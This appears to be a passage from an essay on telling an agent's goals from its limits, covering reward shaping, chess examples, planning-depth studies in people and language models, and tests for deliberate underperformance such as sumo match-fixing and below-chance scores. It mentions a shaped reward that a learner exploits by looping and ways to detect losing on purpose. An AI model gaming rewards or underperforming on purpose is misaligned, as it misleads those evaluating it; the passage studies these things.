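Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, presents a result that Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published in 1999. The first example is a bicycle that loses 1 point with every step and earns 100 for reaching the goal. A designer adds 3 points for each step in the right direction. A step forward then earns 2 points and a step back loses 1, so the bicycle gains a point by going forward and back again. It can earn more by doing this indefinitely than by reaching the goal.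 In a similar case in 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles around the starting point.

Ng, Harada and Russell's solution is to give every state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, and to add this reward for moving from s to s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount on later rewards. Without discounting, moving to a state with higher potential earns points and moving back costs the same number, so the bicycle's round trip earns no bonus and it still pays 2 points for the two steps. (The refundable points for material mentioned earlier work in the same way.)

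They proved that adding F never changes which policies are best. Let Q*(s, a) be the value of taking action a in state s and acting perfectly from then on. Q*(s, a) equals the average, over possible next states, of the immediate reward plus γ times the value of the best action in the next state. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides and rearranging gives the same kind of equation for the task with the extra rewards, whose values are Q*(s, a) − Φ(s). The same Φ(s) is subtracted for every action in a state, so the best action remains the best. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the result by describing every change to a reward function that preserves the best policies. The original theorem is about a single agent, so in chess it applies to a player whose opponent has a fixed way of playing.

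A player who could calculate everything would therefore choose equally well with any potential. For a player who looks only one step ahead, the potential can decide the move, so better subgoals can replace deeper search. Suppose Φ is the true value function V*, which gives the value of each state under perfect play. The best action then has an average shaped reward of zero and every worse action has a negative one, so a player who always takes the action with the highest immediate shaped reward will play perfectly. Without discounting, the values must account for the rules that end long games as draws; otherwise she could shuffle her pieces forever in a winning position.

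The potential can also reward subgoals explicitly. In one of the 1999 experiments an agent has to collect four flags in order and then go to a goal square. One of the potentials is

Φ = −((5 − n − 0.5) / 5) × t

where n is the number of subgoals already achieved and t is an estimate of the number of steps to the goal. If t is 20, each flag raises the potential by 4 points, so the agent gets a reward for the first flag before it has ever reached the goal.

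A good Φ is hard to find. To have the true values for chess, a player would have to know who wins from every position, which amounts to complete knowledge of the game. Klassen suggests approximating them, and designers of modern chess programs train value networks to do much the same. But if a master's subgoals are good because they approximate the true values, then having better goals also means knowing more about chess.

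*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proves a precise version of this for programs that learn from experience. Two learners estimate how much future reward each action will bring. The first gets the shaping reward F. The second instead starts with Φ(s) added to all its estimates for state s. Φ is something like a desire in the first learner and something like a belief in the second.

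Suppose both learners move from a state with a potential of 2 to one with a potential of 5, with no other reward and no discounting, and the first learner's estimates all start at 0. The first learner gets a shaping reward of 5 − 2 = 3, which is 3 more than it expected. The second gets no reward, but it moves from a state it valued at 2 to one it values at 5, so its result is also 3 better than it expected. Both raise their estimate for that action by the same amount. Wiewiora proves that their updates stay equal over any sequence of experiences, as long as both learners have the same experiences. They also choose every action with the same probability if their choices depend only on differences between the estimates in a state, as they do under almost all the usual rules, including the exponential one.

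If both go on to learn the task fully, they end up with different estimates. The second learner's estimates approach the true values as experience corrects its initial opinion. The first learner still gets points for reaching states with high potential, but its estimates account for losing them later. Their choices are the same throughout, so for learners like these, nobody could tell from a record of their moves whether "open files are good" is a belief or a desire.

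This applies only when the bonus a player gets from something she likes is later taken back. The bicycle's 3-point bonus was never taken back, and it changed the best policy. Similarly, a chess player who enjoys every check for its own sake may keep giving checks when another move would win.

### A queen that White should leave alone

The following position, with White to move, shows how much a subgoal can matter. The letters a to h label the files from White's left, and the numbers 1 to 8 label the ranks from White's side.

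- White has a king on h2, a rook on h4, a bishop on f6, and pawns on c4 and g5.
- Black has a king on h8, a queen on g7, and pawns on a2, f7 and h7.

White's bishop can take the queen. Black's king then takes the bishop, and Black threatens to move the pawn from a2 to a1 and make a new queen. The bishop had been guarding a1 from the other end of the long diagonal. White's rook can't reach a1 in time because White's king and c-pawn block it. Black soon has a queen against a rook and should win.

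White wins by moving the rook to e4, which captures nothing and gives no check. She threatens checkmate with the rook on e8. The black queen can't block the check, because leaving the diagonal would expose the king to the bishop. If Black makes a new queen on a1, White checkmates at once. If he does anything else, White wins the old queen and then either gives checkmate or gets her rook to e1 in time to stop the pawn.

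Clara plays White and wants to win. For each of her possible moves, she considers Black's most damaging reply, then adds up the pieces using Shannon's values. She starts 2 points behind.

| Clara's move | Black's most damaging reply, by her count | Her count after it | Result with best play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bishop takes queen | King takes bishop | +4 | Black wins |
| Rook to e4 | Pawn becomes a queen | −10 | White wins |

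She takes the queen. If she used the true values instead, with +1 for a winning position and −1 for a losing one, she wouldn't have to consider Black's reply. Taking the queen would change the value from +1 to −1, and the rook move would leave it at +1, so she would move the rook. Her final goal would be the same, and she would search less.

Hugo plays the same position and sees everything in it, including the new black queen and the checkmate he could have had. But he doesn't care about the result. His final goal is to capture the queen on g7 as soon as possible, so he takes it too.

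Clara and Hugo could both truthfully say "I wanted the queen". Clara wanted it because she thought it would help her win, and was wrong, while Hugo made no mistake. Nobody could tell them apart by this move, though they might choose different moves in another position. Clara would want to take her move back if someone pointed out the pawn on a2, but Hugo wouldn't.

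## Skill as deeper search and cleaner execution

Clara took the black queen because she looked only as far as Black's next move. If she had looked a little further, she would have seen the winning rook move. Another player might find that move and then let go of the rook one square too soon. Neither fault obviously comes from a difference in goals or world models.

### A model of four-in-a-row players

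Psychologists have argued for decades about whether skilled players look further ahead. De Groot found that chess grandmasters and strong amateurs hardly differed in how far they looked ahead, but all of his players were already good. The question is also hard to settle in chess because researchers have struggled to build models that predict an individual player's moves.

In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) turned to a simpler game. Two players take turns to place pieces on a board of four rows and nine columns, and the first to get four in a line wins. Beginners learn the rules in a minute, but the game has about 10^16 unfinished positions, which leaves plenty of room for planning. The researchers' model of a player chooses each move as follows:

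1. It ignores some features of the position at random, to imitate lapses of attention.
2. It scores the position after each candidate move by adding up weighted features, such as pieces near the centre and three in a row, with some random noise.
3. It discards the moves with low scores, which is known as *pruning*.
4. It takes the line of play that looks best for both sides so far, adds the possible next moves at the end of it, and revises the scores of the earlier moves.
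5. After repeating steps 2 to 4 for a while, it plays the move with the highest score.

A program may score a move at 2.3, then find a reply that leaves a position worth only 0.3. It lowers the move's score to 0.3 and may turn to another move that scored 1.8. Pruning moves that look bad saves a lot of work but risks missing a win that starts with one of them.

Van Opheusden and colleagues used each person's moves to estimate the model's weights, lapse rate, search size, pruning and noise. With these estimates, the model predicted about 41 per cent of the moves that 40 people made on a 36-square board, in games not used for the estimates. Observers who watched short stretches of play could barely tell the model from a human, guessing right 55 per cent of the time.

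### What practice changed

Thirty people then played against computer opponents over five sessions and gained an average of 90 Elo points. The researchers compared planning depth (the length of the line of play that the model predicts), lapse rate (how often it leaves out a feature) and quality of evaluation (how closely its scores match the true values of positions) across the sessions. They also analysed 1,000 people who had played at least 100 games of a mobile version in their own time.

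| Measure | Laboratory | Elo points gained in the laboratory | Mobile app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning depth | Rose | +36 | Rose |
| Lapse rate | Fell | +46 | Fell |
| Quality of evaluation | Fell slightly | −7 | Rose |

The laboratory players improved by looking further ahead and overlooking less, but they got no better at evaluating positions. The three figures add up to 75 points, so the model doesn't explain all of the gain. App users started with worse evaluations than the laboratory players and did improve them. Van Opheusden and colleagues suggest that the laboratory players had little left to learn about which patterns matter. In chess, where the important features are much less obvious, they expect experts to have better evaluations as well.

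Deeper search doesn't always make a player stronger. In another experiment, people had 5, 10 or 20 seconds for each move. With more time, they planned further ahead but played no better. In the model, this is because they also overlooked more features at the longest limit, which cancelled out the benefit.

The increase in planning depth with expertise is more certain than the depth itself. The model fits people best when it plans four to six moves ahead, which is more than players say they do. Van Opheusden and colleagues note that the model plans the later moves only loosely and often continues searching after its choice has settled. When they let the search stop early, their depth estimates fell but still increased with expertise.

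Better perception may also make deeper search possible. In a memory test, the stronger players were better at reconstructing the features that the model uses to evaluate positions. The researchers suggest that someone who sees these features clearly can evaluate more positions in the same time, and so look further ahead. In *Searching for answers*, Gobet and Waters (2023) treat the study as a contribution to the debate over whether expertise comes mostly from recognising patterns or from looking ahead.

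Lapses of attention are hard to place in the five-part division. A player who overlooks three in a row still knows what it means, so her general understanding of the game isn't at fault, but for that move she has a false picture of the board. If such lapses count as failures of the world model, then the largest item in the table belongs under world models, even though no lesson about the game would correct them.

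### Playing a game for the first time

People seem to search very little when they first play a game. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026) invented 121 variations on games like tic-tac-toe, with different boards and winning conditions. They had 302 people play some of them against each other, once each.

Collins and colleagues' model of a novice looks one step ahead. It scores each move by how much it helps the player's own line and how much it blocks the opponent's, then chooses with some randomness. They compared it with a random player and with an "expert" based on the four-in-a-row model, which searches about five moves deep and has a more refined evaluation. The novice model predicted people's choices best across 9,892 moves. It did worse on unusual games, such as those in which completing a line loses. Deeper models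 did about as well as the novice model towards the end of a game.

The two studies' results for beginners seem to conflict, since van Opheusden and colleagues estimated search depths of several moves even in people's early games. But their players had many games to learn from, while Collins and colleagues' players had one. The two models also differ in more than depth, and a loose plan for the fifth move may differ little from no plan. Both studies indicate that people can start with the right goal and a correct understanding of the rules, and still have a lot to learn about searching ahead.

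### Language models on the same board

When a language model reasons in writing before it moves, researchers can read its search instead of inferring it. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a four-in-a-row tournament in which each pair of 27 models played four games, 1,404 in all. Some companies release only summaries of their models' reasoning, so the researchers analysed the 14 models whose full reasoning they could read. They used another language model to turn each text into a tree of the moves the player considered, and checked a sample of these trees against ones people had drawn up.

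Models that considered more moves won more often. The benefit came from breadth, the number of different first moves a model considered. Depth made no significant difference once the researchers controlled for breadth. The models' longest lines averaged between 1 and 3.5 moves, counting each side's moves separately, compared with an estimated 4 to 6 for people. The analysis could easily miss a modest effect of depth because it included only 14 models, and depth and breadth tended to rise together.

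Two further tests make it more convincing. First, Chen and colleagues tried to predict each move from the written search, using either the whole tree or only the scores of the positions directly after each candidate move. The shallow method predicted better for every language model they tested. When only one method was right, it was the shallow one 1,236 times and the full tree 512 times. Van Opheusden and colleagues had found the opposite in people.

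Second, the researchers deleted parts of the reasoning of three models and let each model choose again. Without the paragraphs about the move it had chosen, a model chose a different move in 32 to 60 per cent of turns. When the researchers put back only what it had written about that move and its immediate consequences, the figure fell to between 2.5 and 4.5 per cent. Putting back the deeper analysis made almost no further difference, so the long variations the models wrote out had little effect on their choices.

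The stronger people in these studies look further ahead, while the stronger language models consider more moves. The stronger models also gave more weight to their opponents' threats, which is a difference in evaluation. The comparison is limited because the researchers read the models' search from the text they wrote but inferred people's search from the moves they played. A language model might also look ahead inside its network without writing it down, as some chess networks appear to, and models newer than those in the tournament may plan differently.

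### Inferring a player's limits from her moves

The exponential rule from earlier treats a weak player as one who often fails to choose the move she values most, so her chance of falling into a trap depends on how much it damages her position. A player who can only search two moves ahead avoids a trap that closes on the next move but falls into an equally damaging one that closes five moves later. An observer can therefore tell the two players apart by comparing how they handle traps of different lengths.

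Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, use this difference to estimate goals and limits together. They describe an agent in a maze that heads for an orange star when the route there is easy to find. When the route is harder to find but not longer, the agent goes to a blue star instead. Someone who ignored the difficulty of the search would think the agent's preferences had changed.

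The method gives each player a *budget*, the number of steps she searches before choosing a move. The program looks for the goals and budgets that make her recorded moves most probable. Repeating the whole search for every possible budget would be slow, but many searches can stop at any point and return their best answer so far. A search 20 steps deep passes through all the shallower ones, so the program gets their answers with almost no extra computation.

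Jacob and colleagues tested the method on simulated agents that searched 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead in a maze with five exits. The method recovered these search limits almost perfectly and predicted 44 per cent of the agents' next moves, compared with 20 per cent for the exponential rule. They think the remaining errors came entirely from wrong estimates of how much the agents valued each exit. The agents' limits therefore seem to have been easier to recover than their goals, even though the agents were built to fit the model exactly.

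They also applied the method to human chess games and found that players' estimated budgets correlated with measures of their skill. In their general set-up, though, members of a population share a goal, such as winning at chess, and differ only in their limits. The correlation shows that differences in search can account for differences in strength, but it doesn't test whether weaker players have a different goal.

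### Sensitivity and consistency

An older approach measures the quality of a player's decisions without modelling how she makes them. Regan and Biswas, in *Psychometric Modeling of Decision Making Via Game Play*, had a strong chess program give a value to each move available in a position. They then described the player with two numbers, *sensitivity* (s) and *consistency* (c), which fix how often she picks a move that is worse than the best one by an amount δ:

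P(move) = P(best move)^α, where α = exp((δ / s)^c)

The amount δ is adjusted so that a pawn counts for less when one side is already far ahead. If a player chooses between two moves that differ by exactly s, she finds the better one about two times in three, whatever her consistency c. A player with a lower s can therefore distinguish moves that are closer in value. Consistency matters more for large mistakes. If the moves differ by four times s, she picks the worse one about 20 per cent of the time when c is 0.5, but only 5 per cent of the time when c is 1.

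Regan and Biswas fitted these numbers to tournament games from 2006 to 2009 and converted them into Elo ratings. On a standard set of positions, they expected a player rated 2200 to lose about 0.09 pawns a move and one rated 2700 to lose about 0.06. They then rated the players in world championship matches from 1972 to 2012 by their moves alone. Their estimates averaged 2739, compared with an average official rating of 2741. Estimates for individual matches were much rougher. Vladimir Kramnik was rated 2772 in 2008, but the estimate from his moves in that year's match was 2534, with a margin of error of nearly 300 points either way.

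Neither number shows why a player makes mistakes. A low consistency could come from shallow search, poor evaluation or carelessness. The model also rests on the assumption that making a move better never makes a player less likely to choose it. Regan and Biswas question this assumption because weaker players may prefer weaker moves. Clara's rook move is the best on the board, so the model gives it the highest probability, even though it looks like a disaster to her.

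They propose adding a third number for how deeply a player typically thinks. A chess program's evaluation of a move often changes as it searches further. If a player keeps choosing moves that look good at depth four and bad at depth eight, she probably stops somewhere in between.

### Mistakes in performance

All these methods treat a player's move as the one she meant to make. In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe describes a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the list says butter and he comes home with margarine, he can't correct the mistake by changing the list, because the mistake is in what he did. If the detective writes "butter" for the margarine, the mistake is in the detective's record. Anscombe borrows a phrase from Theophrastus and calls the shopper's mistake one of performance rather than judgement.

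Clara made a mistake of judgement, since she did exactly what she had decided to do. The player who let go of the rook too soon made a mistake of performance. He wants his move back at once, while Clara would want hers back only after someone showed her the pawn on a2. By this test, the lapses in four-in-a-row are also mistakes of judgement, because a player who overlooks a threat still puts her piece where she meant to. The 46 points that people gained from better attention are therefore not evidence about execution.

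Even a highly trained movement varies from one attempt to the next. In *A Central Source of Movement Variability* (2006), Mark Churchland, Afsheen Afshar and Krishna Shenoy recorded neurons in monkeys that had practised a reaching task intensively. Small differences in the neurons' activity before a reach predicted small differences in the reach itself. They estimated that at least half of the variation probably arose during preparation, rather than from noise in the nerves and muscles during the movement. A monkey could therefore have the same target every time and still prepare a slightly different movement, so some errors that appear to be in execution begin in preparation.

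Noise of this kind can also change where a sensible player aims. Suppose Vera's serves scatter around her target with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, and Nina's with a standard deviation of 30. If both aim 20 centimetres inside the line, Vera hits about 2 per cent of her serves out and Nina about 25 per cent. To miss as rarely as Vera, Nina has to aim 60 centimetres inside. She wants and believes the same things as Vera but has a less steady arm. An observer might wrongly conclude that she likes safe serves or doesn't know that serves near the line win points.

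### Limited search as ignorance

Someone who thinks skill is knowledge can reply that Clara's search failed only in that she didn't know what would happen after she took the queen. This reply has the advantage of treating a remembered result and a calculated one alike, and either would have saved her.

But calling every failure of search ignorance makes it hard to explain why thinking for longer helps. Chen and colleagues entered one language model, GPT-OSS-120B, in their tournament at two levels of reasoning effort. Both versions had the same network and training, but the one that reasoned for longer searched larger trees and won more of its games. If skill depended only on what a player had already learned, the two should have been equally strong. Any extra knowledge the longer-reasoning version had by the time it moved came from computing, which is the difference that the search view was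 meant to describe.

The search view is also limited, because looking further helps only a player who can predict what she will find. If she guesses each move in a line correctly 80 per cent of the time, she has a 64 per cent chance of predicting the next two moves correctly but only a 33 per cent chance of predicting the next five. Chen and colleagues suggest that language models may ignore their own deep analysis for this reason. A short search may be sensible for a player who predicts badly, and she would need a better world model before searching further helped her much.

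### Limited search as a wish to save effort

The other way to account for search is to attribute it to what people want. Thinking takes time and effort, and according to the theory of *resource rationality*, people use these limited resources about as well as they can. In the made-up example below, a win is worth 1 to a player, and each extra step she looks ahead improves her chances less than the one before.

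| Moves ahead | Chance of winning | Value if each move costs 0.02 | Value if each move costs 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

A player with a penalty of 0.02 for each extra move she looks ahead does best to stop at four moves, and one with a penalty of 0.04 does best to stop at three. The second player is weaker, but she isn't making a mistake by her own standards.

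Some evidence suggests that people adjust their search in this way. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* reports an experiment in which people planned routes to collect gems, in problems that required looking between one and eight steps ahead. The model that best matched their first attempts looked exactly as far ahead as each problem required. People who can plan eight steps ahead evidently don't do so when one is enough, so a shallow search may reflect the demands of the problem more than the person's ability.

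People also weigh effort against things other than winning. In Collins and colleagues' experiment, players could offer each other a draw. Those who received an offer tended to accept or refuse according to their prospects, but they were more willing to play on in games that people found fun.

Unlike a fixed limit, this account explains why people search less when less is at stake. But the second player's cost in the table could be twice as high because she dislikes thinking twice as much, or because she dislikes it equally but needs twice as long to work out each move. Only the first is a difference in what she wants. Counting every limit on search as a preference also implies that no one is ever unable to see a combination. Yet a player may want to win above all else and still lose track after three moves, and her preferences don't explain that limit.

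Van Opheusden and colleagues paid the four-in-a-row players 12 dollars an hour whether they won or lost, so the players had no financial reason to try hard. In later sessions they looked further ahead but also moved faster, so they must have been fitting more search into less time. This counts against the explanation that they had started to enjoy the game and were willing to spend longer on it. They may have been concentrating harder, but it seems more likely that looking ahead had become easier for them.

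## How to tell not trying from not knowing

In Plato's *Hippias Minor*, Socrates asks the sophist Hippias to compare a runner who runs slowly on purpose with one who can't help it. Hippias agrees that the first is the better runner. He says the same about a wrestler who falls on purpose, a singer who means to sing out of tune and an archer who means to miss. He even accepts that a doctor who harms patients deliberately knows more medicine than one who harms them by accident.

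Socrates then applies the pattern to character. He argues that if justice is a power or a kind of knowledge, the person who does wrong on purpose "would be no other than the good man". Hippias won't accept this, and Socrates admits that he can't either.

In *Metaphysics*, Aristotle replies that the argument misleads because limping on purpose only means imitating a limp. A man who chose to be really lame would presumably be worse than one who was lame against his will. In *Nicomachean Ethics*, he says more generally that the person who errs willingly is preferable in a craft, but worse in practical wisdom and the virtues. A pianist who plays a wrong note as a joke is no worse a pianist, but someone who is cruel as a joke is less kind, because being kind includes wanting to be kind. Stefou's *Does the Good Man Do Injustice Voluntarily?* defends Plato similarly, arguing that the just man refuses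 to do injustice because he doesn't desire it.

Chess is a craft in this sense. Elsewhere in the *Metaphysics*, Aristotle says that a power based on reason can produce contrary effects, and that "desire or will" determines which one it produces. A chess player's skill likewise lets her win or lose, but doesn't determine which she wants. The father who loses to his daughter on purpose needs some of his skill to make the loss look real.

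A strong player can win or lose on purpose, but a weak player can usually only lose. A win against a good opponent is therefore fair evidence of ability, while a loss could mean either that the player didn't try or that she didn't know how to win. To find out whether she could have won, an observer has to get her to succeed at something. If she never does, he still can't be certain that she lacks the ability.

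### Raising the stakes

People don't become much better at something in an afternoon, so if a player's results jump when more depends on them, she probably hadn't been doing her best before.

*Winning Isn't Everything* (Duggan and Levitt, 2002) applied this reasoning to more than 32,000 bouts between Japan's top sumo wrestlers. Each wrestler fights 15 times in a tournament, and his eighth win secures a promotion and is worth about 11 places in the rankings, compared with about three for an ordinary win. On the last day, a wrestler with seven wins and seven losses therefore has far more at stake than an opponent who already has eight wins.

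Only 12.2 per cent of wrestlers finished with seven wins, while 26.0 per cent finished with eight. Both shares would be 19.6 per cent if every bout were a coin toss. On the last day, wrestlers who needed one more win to reach eight got it about 75 per cent of the time instead of 50. The effect was just as large when Duggan and Levitt compared these bouts with other bouts between the same two men, so a difference in skill can't explain it.

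A wrestler who needed the win might have won more often because he tried harder or because his opponent let him win. Duggan and Levitt separated these explanations by looking at the next bout between the same pair. Wrestlers who had won when they needed to won about 10 percentage points less often than usual in that next bout, then returned to normal. Those who had needed the win and lost showed no such dip. This suggests that some opponents had let them win in return for a later loss, because trying harder in one bout gives a wrestler no reason to lose the next one against the same man.

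Other evidence pointed to match-fixing. The advantage disappeared in three tournaments held while the press was covering match-fixing allegations, and when the opponent was in the running for a prize. Two former wrestlers had publicly named 29 men as corrupt and 14 as honest. When two of the supposedly corrupt men met, the one who needed the win was 26 percentage points more likely to win than usual, while bouts involving a supposedly honest man showed no significant effect. Duggan and Levitt thought it unlikely that opponents were simply being kind, because a loss costs a wrestler roughly $10,000. In 2011, text messages on wrestlers' phones exposed match-fixing in the sport.

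These figures are weaker evidence about any particular bout. If fixing explains all the extra wins, about half of these last-day bouts were fixed, because fixing turns an even chance into a certainty. Out of 100 such bouts, the wrestler who needed the win would win 50 by arrangement and 25 honestly, so someone who accused all 75 of these winners would be wrong about a third of them.

In *Measuring Success in Education*, Gneezy, List and colleagues (2017) raised the stakes of a test to find out whether American pupils do badly on international tests partly because they don't try. In 2012 the United States came 36th in mathematics on PISA, a test of 15-year-olds in dozens of countries, and Shanghai came first. The researchers gave 25 old PISA questions to 447 pupils in two American high schools and 280 in three Shanghai schools, who had 25 minutes to answer them.

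Just before the test, a randomly chosen half of the American classes (or, in one school, of the pupils) received an envelope with 25 one-dollar bills. The researchers told them they would lose a dollar for each question they got wrong or left blank. The Shanghai pupils received an equivalent offer in yuan. None of the pupils knew about the money in advance, so it couldn't have made them study harder.

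| | United States | Shanghai |
|---|---|---|
| Extra correct answers with the money | 1.36 to 1.59 | 0.22 to 0.25 |
| Statistically significant? | Yes | No |

The American pupils who stood to lose money attempted about 10 percentage points more of the questions in the second half of the test. They also got a larger share of their answers right, so they weren't just guessing more. The version of the study that Gneezy and colleagues published in 2019 added a fourth Shanghai school and reported the same pattern.

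The money also revealed two causes of low scores within the American group. Pupils whose earlier results predicted fewer than about 11 correct answers attempted more questions when they had money at stake, but got hardly any more right. They seem to have tried harder, but they didn't know enough mathematics. Pupils nearer the national average gained the most, so some of their wrong answers came from a lack of effort.

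Gneezy and colleagues estimate that the same improvement on the real test would have moved the United States from 36th to about 19th. That would still have left it well behind Shanghai, so effort on test day seems to explain only part of the gap.

A lack of response to the money is harder to interpret. The Shanghai pupils may already have been trying as hard as they could, as Gneezy and colleagues believe, or they may have cared too little about 90 yuan. The boys improved by an estimated 1.13 questions, which suggests that not everyone was at their limit. Someone may also keep hiding her ability because her reason for doing so matters more to her than $25.

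Even when a prize improves players' results, it can remain unclear why they did worse before. Suppose a prize doubles the worth of a win to the noisy, half-hearted and mistaken players described earlier, who all chose among three moves 55, 33 and 12 per cent of the time. Under the exponential rule, all three would now choose those moves 71, 26 and 4 per cent of the time, exactly like the strong player. The improvement would prove that they could choose better, but not whether carelessness, indifference or underrating the differences between moves had held them back.

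The prize wouldn't help a player who believes the wrong move is best. Clara took the black queen because she thought it would help her win, so a thousand-pound prize would only make her more eager to take it.

### Scores below chance

A pupil takes a test of 20 questions with four options each. If she knows nothing and guesses, she gets five right on average and has about a 0.3 per cent chance, (3/4)^20, of missing all 20. A score of zero therefore suggests that she recognised the right answers and deliberately avoided them.

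Psychologists use the same reasoning to identify people who fake memory loss. They show a person some pictures and later ask which of two pictures she saw before. Someone who remembers nothing should be right about half the time, and has about a 0.6 per cent chance of getting four or fewer right out of 20.

If 1,000 pupils guess every answer on the first test, about three will score zero without any knowledge. A zero on a single paper that a teacher already found suspicious is therefore better evidence of knowledge than a zero found by searching a whole city's papers.

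False beliefs can also push a score below chance. A child who thinks that a larger denominator makes a larger fraction will say that 1/8 is bigger than 1/2. If she is asked to pick the largest of four such fractions, she will be wrong every time even though she is trying. Memory tests largely avoid this problem, because someone who has forgotten the pictures has no reason to prefer the wrong one.

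A faker can avoid detection by aiming for five right answers, or by ignoring the questions and choosing at random. The test detects only fakers who score well below chance, so a score near chance is no evidence that the pupil is honest.

In chess, an observer could test whether a player is losing on purpose by pairing them with an opponent that picks legal moves at random. Such an opponent seldom finds checkmate even when it is available, so a player who regularly loses to it is almost certainly helping it win. Losing 70 games out of 100 to a competent opponent is not evidence of this, because someone who knew only how the pieces move would lose at least as many.

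If Shallow Green, the weak chess program, regularly beats the random player, we have reason to reject the suggestion that it is trying to lose. Its moves are better for winning than moves chosen with no aim. It could still be trying to lose, but only if it is worse at losing than a player who isn't trying to do anything.

### A position where the explanations diverge

The observer can also choose a position in which players with different goals should make different moves. The simplest idea is to offer a player both a checkmate and a free queen. In this position, White is to move:

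- White has a king on g1, a rook on e4, and pawns on f2, g2 and h2.
- Black has a king on g8, a queen on h4, and pawns on f7, g7 and h7.

White can move the rook to e8, which is checkmate because Black's own pawns block the king's escape, or capture the undefended queen. A player who wants to win should give mate. Hugo, who cares only about capturing the queen, should take it, since checkmate would end the game with the queen still on the board.

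But taking the queen also leaves White with an easy win. A player who wants to win and doesn't mind waiting has little reason to prefer the mate. If she thinks she has a 99 per cent chance of winning after the capture, then under the exponential rule with β = 10 she chooses mate over the capture only about 52 per cent of the time.

The observer can fix this by adding a black rook on c2. White's rook can still give mate on e8, but if it takes the queen instead, the black rook now checkmates White on c1.

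| White player | Without Black's rook | With Black's rook |
|---|---|---|
| Wants to win and sees everything | Gives mate or takes the queen | Gives mate |
| Wants to win but misses both mates | Takes the queen | Takes the queen |
| Wants only the queen | Takes the queen | Takes the queen |
| Wants to lose and sees everything | Leaves her rook for the queen to take | Takes the queen |

A player who gives mate while the black rook is on the board almost certainly wanted neither to lose nor only to capture the queen. Clara would pass, because she considers Black's replies to each of her moves and would notice that he has none. Using both positions also distinguishes the player who wants to lose from the one who wants the queen, although both capture the queen in the second position.

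The weakness is in the second and third rows, where a beginner who misses the mates makes the same moves as someone who wants only the queen. To distinguish them, the observer can tell the player before she moves that the rook mates on e8 and that taking the queen loses. A beginner who wants to win and trusts him will give mate, while Hugo will still take the queen. This test changes what the player knows and keeps the stakes fixed, which is the reverse of the sumo and school studies.

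He can separate only the explanations he has thought of, though. A player might give mate because she has a train to catch.

### Changing the task

In a variant called losing chess, a player wins by getting rid of all her pieces. She must capture whenever she can, and the king can be captured like any other piece. If a player has been losing at ordinary chess because she likes giving her pieces away, she should start winning when she switches to losing chess. If she has been losing because she can't see what her moves lead to, she should do badly at both games.

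But the new game also requires new knowledge. Moving the king's pawn two squares is among the most common opening moves in ordinary chess, but in losing chess it lets Black force a win by making White capture one piece after another. A grandmaster who badly wants to win may therefore lose her first few games, and we could infer little from those losses about her ability at ordinary chess.

A researcher could also keep the ordinary rules and pay the player to lose. Losing to a normal opponent is too easy to reveal anything, since anyone can expose her king. It is much harder if the opponent is also trying to avoid giving checkmate. Chess composers set problems like this, called selfmates, in which White must force an unwilling Black to deliver checkmate. Someone who can solve these must understand checkmate very well, even if she usually loses.

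Changing the task works best on a player who has an odd preference but doesn't mind showing it, because someone who wants to look like a beginner will do badly at the new task too.

### How people infer goals

Most people have never studied any of these methods, yet they routinely decide whether someone can't do a thing or won't. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, propose that people reason backwards from what a roughly rational agent would do. They express this with Bayes' rule:

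P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

The first term on the right is how likely the actions would be if the agent had that goal. The second is how likely the goal was before anyone saw the actions.

Suppose that, in the position with the black rook on c2, 95 per cent of beginners want to win and the other 5 per cent want only the queen. Those who want to win miss the mate and take the queen 30 per cent of the time, while those who want the queen take it 99 per cent of the time. The rest of the time, both groups give mate.

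If a player checkmates her opponent, the probability that she wanted only the queen falls from 5 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent. If she takes the queen instead, the probability rises from 5 per cent to only about 15 per cent, because missing a mate is common and wanting only the queen is rare. If she takes the queen again in another position of this kind, it rises to about 36 per cent, assuming the two mistakes are independent. They are not independent for a beginner who has never learned this pattern of checkmate, because she will miss it every time, so the observer should use a different pattern for the second position.

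Baker and colleagues tested whether people's judgements follow the rule. They showed 16 people animations of figures, described as members of an intelligent alien species, moving through simple mazes towards one of three marked goals. The animations paused along the way, and participants rated how likely each goal was.

An agent that turns back halfway may be moving erratically, or it may have changed its mind or gone to complete an errand first. The researchers compared several versions of the model, and in this experiment the version that allowed agents to change their minds matched people's ratings best. It also did better than a simple rule that the agent is heading for whatever it last moved towards.

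In one pair of mazes, the alien walked around a wall on a path that could lead to a goal called B. When the wall was solid, participants thought B was quite likely to be its goal. When the wall had a gap that gave a shorter way to B, they thought this less likely, because an alien heading there should have gone through the gap. Once it turned towards B anyway, they quickly changed their ratings, which the model accounted for as a change of goal.

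An alien that hadn't noticed the gap would have taken the same path without changing its mind. The model rules out this explanation because it assumes that the agent sees the whole maze. Baker and colleagues describe how to add an agent's beliefs but didn't test this. Their experiment shows how people handle the easier half of the problem, which is inferring an agent's goal when they can assume it knows the maze.

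Toddlers can take some account of competence. Jara-Ettinger, Tenenbaum and Schulz (2015), in *Not So Innocent*, showed young children two puppets, one of which could work a toy more easily. When both refused to help someone with it, the children still preferred the more competent puppet, but judged the less competent one nicer.

The inference makes sense if a puppet helps whenever it cares about helping more than it minds the effort. Suppose helping takes 1 unit of effort for the competent puppet and 5 for the other. If both refuse, the competent puppet must value helping at less than 1 unit, while the other need only value it at less than 5 and so may care a good deal. The children could draw this conclusion only because they had already seen how well each puppet worked the toy. They could not have told from a single refusal whether a puppet was unkind or clumsy.

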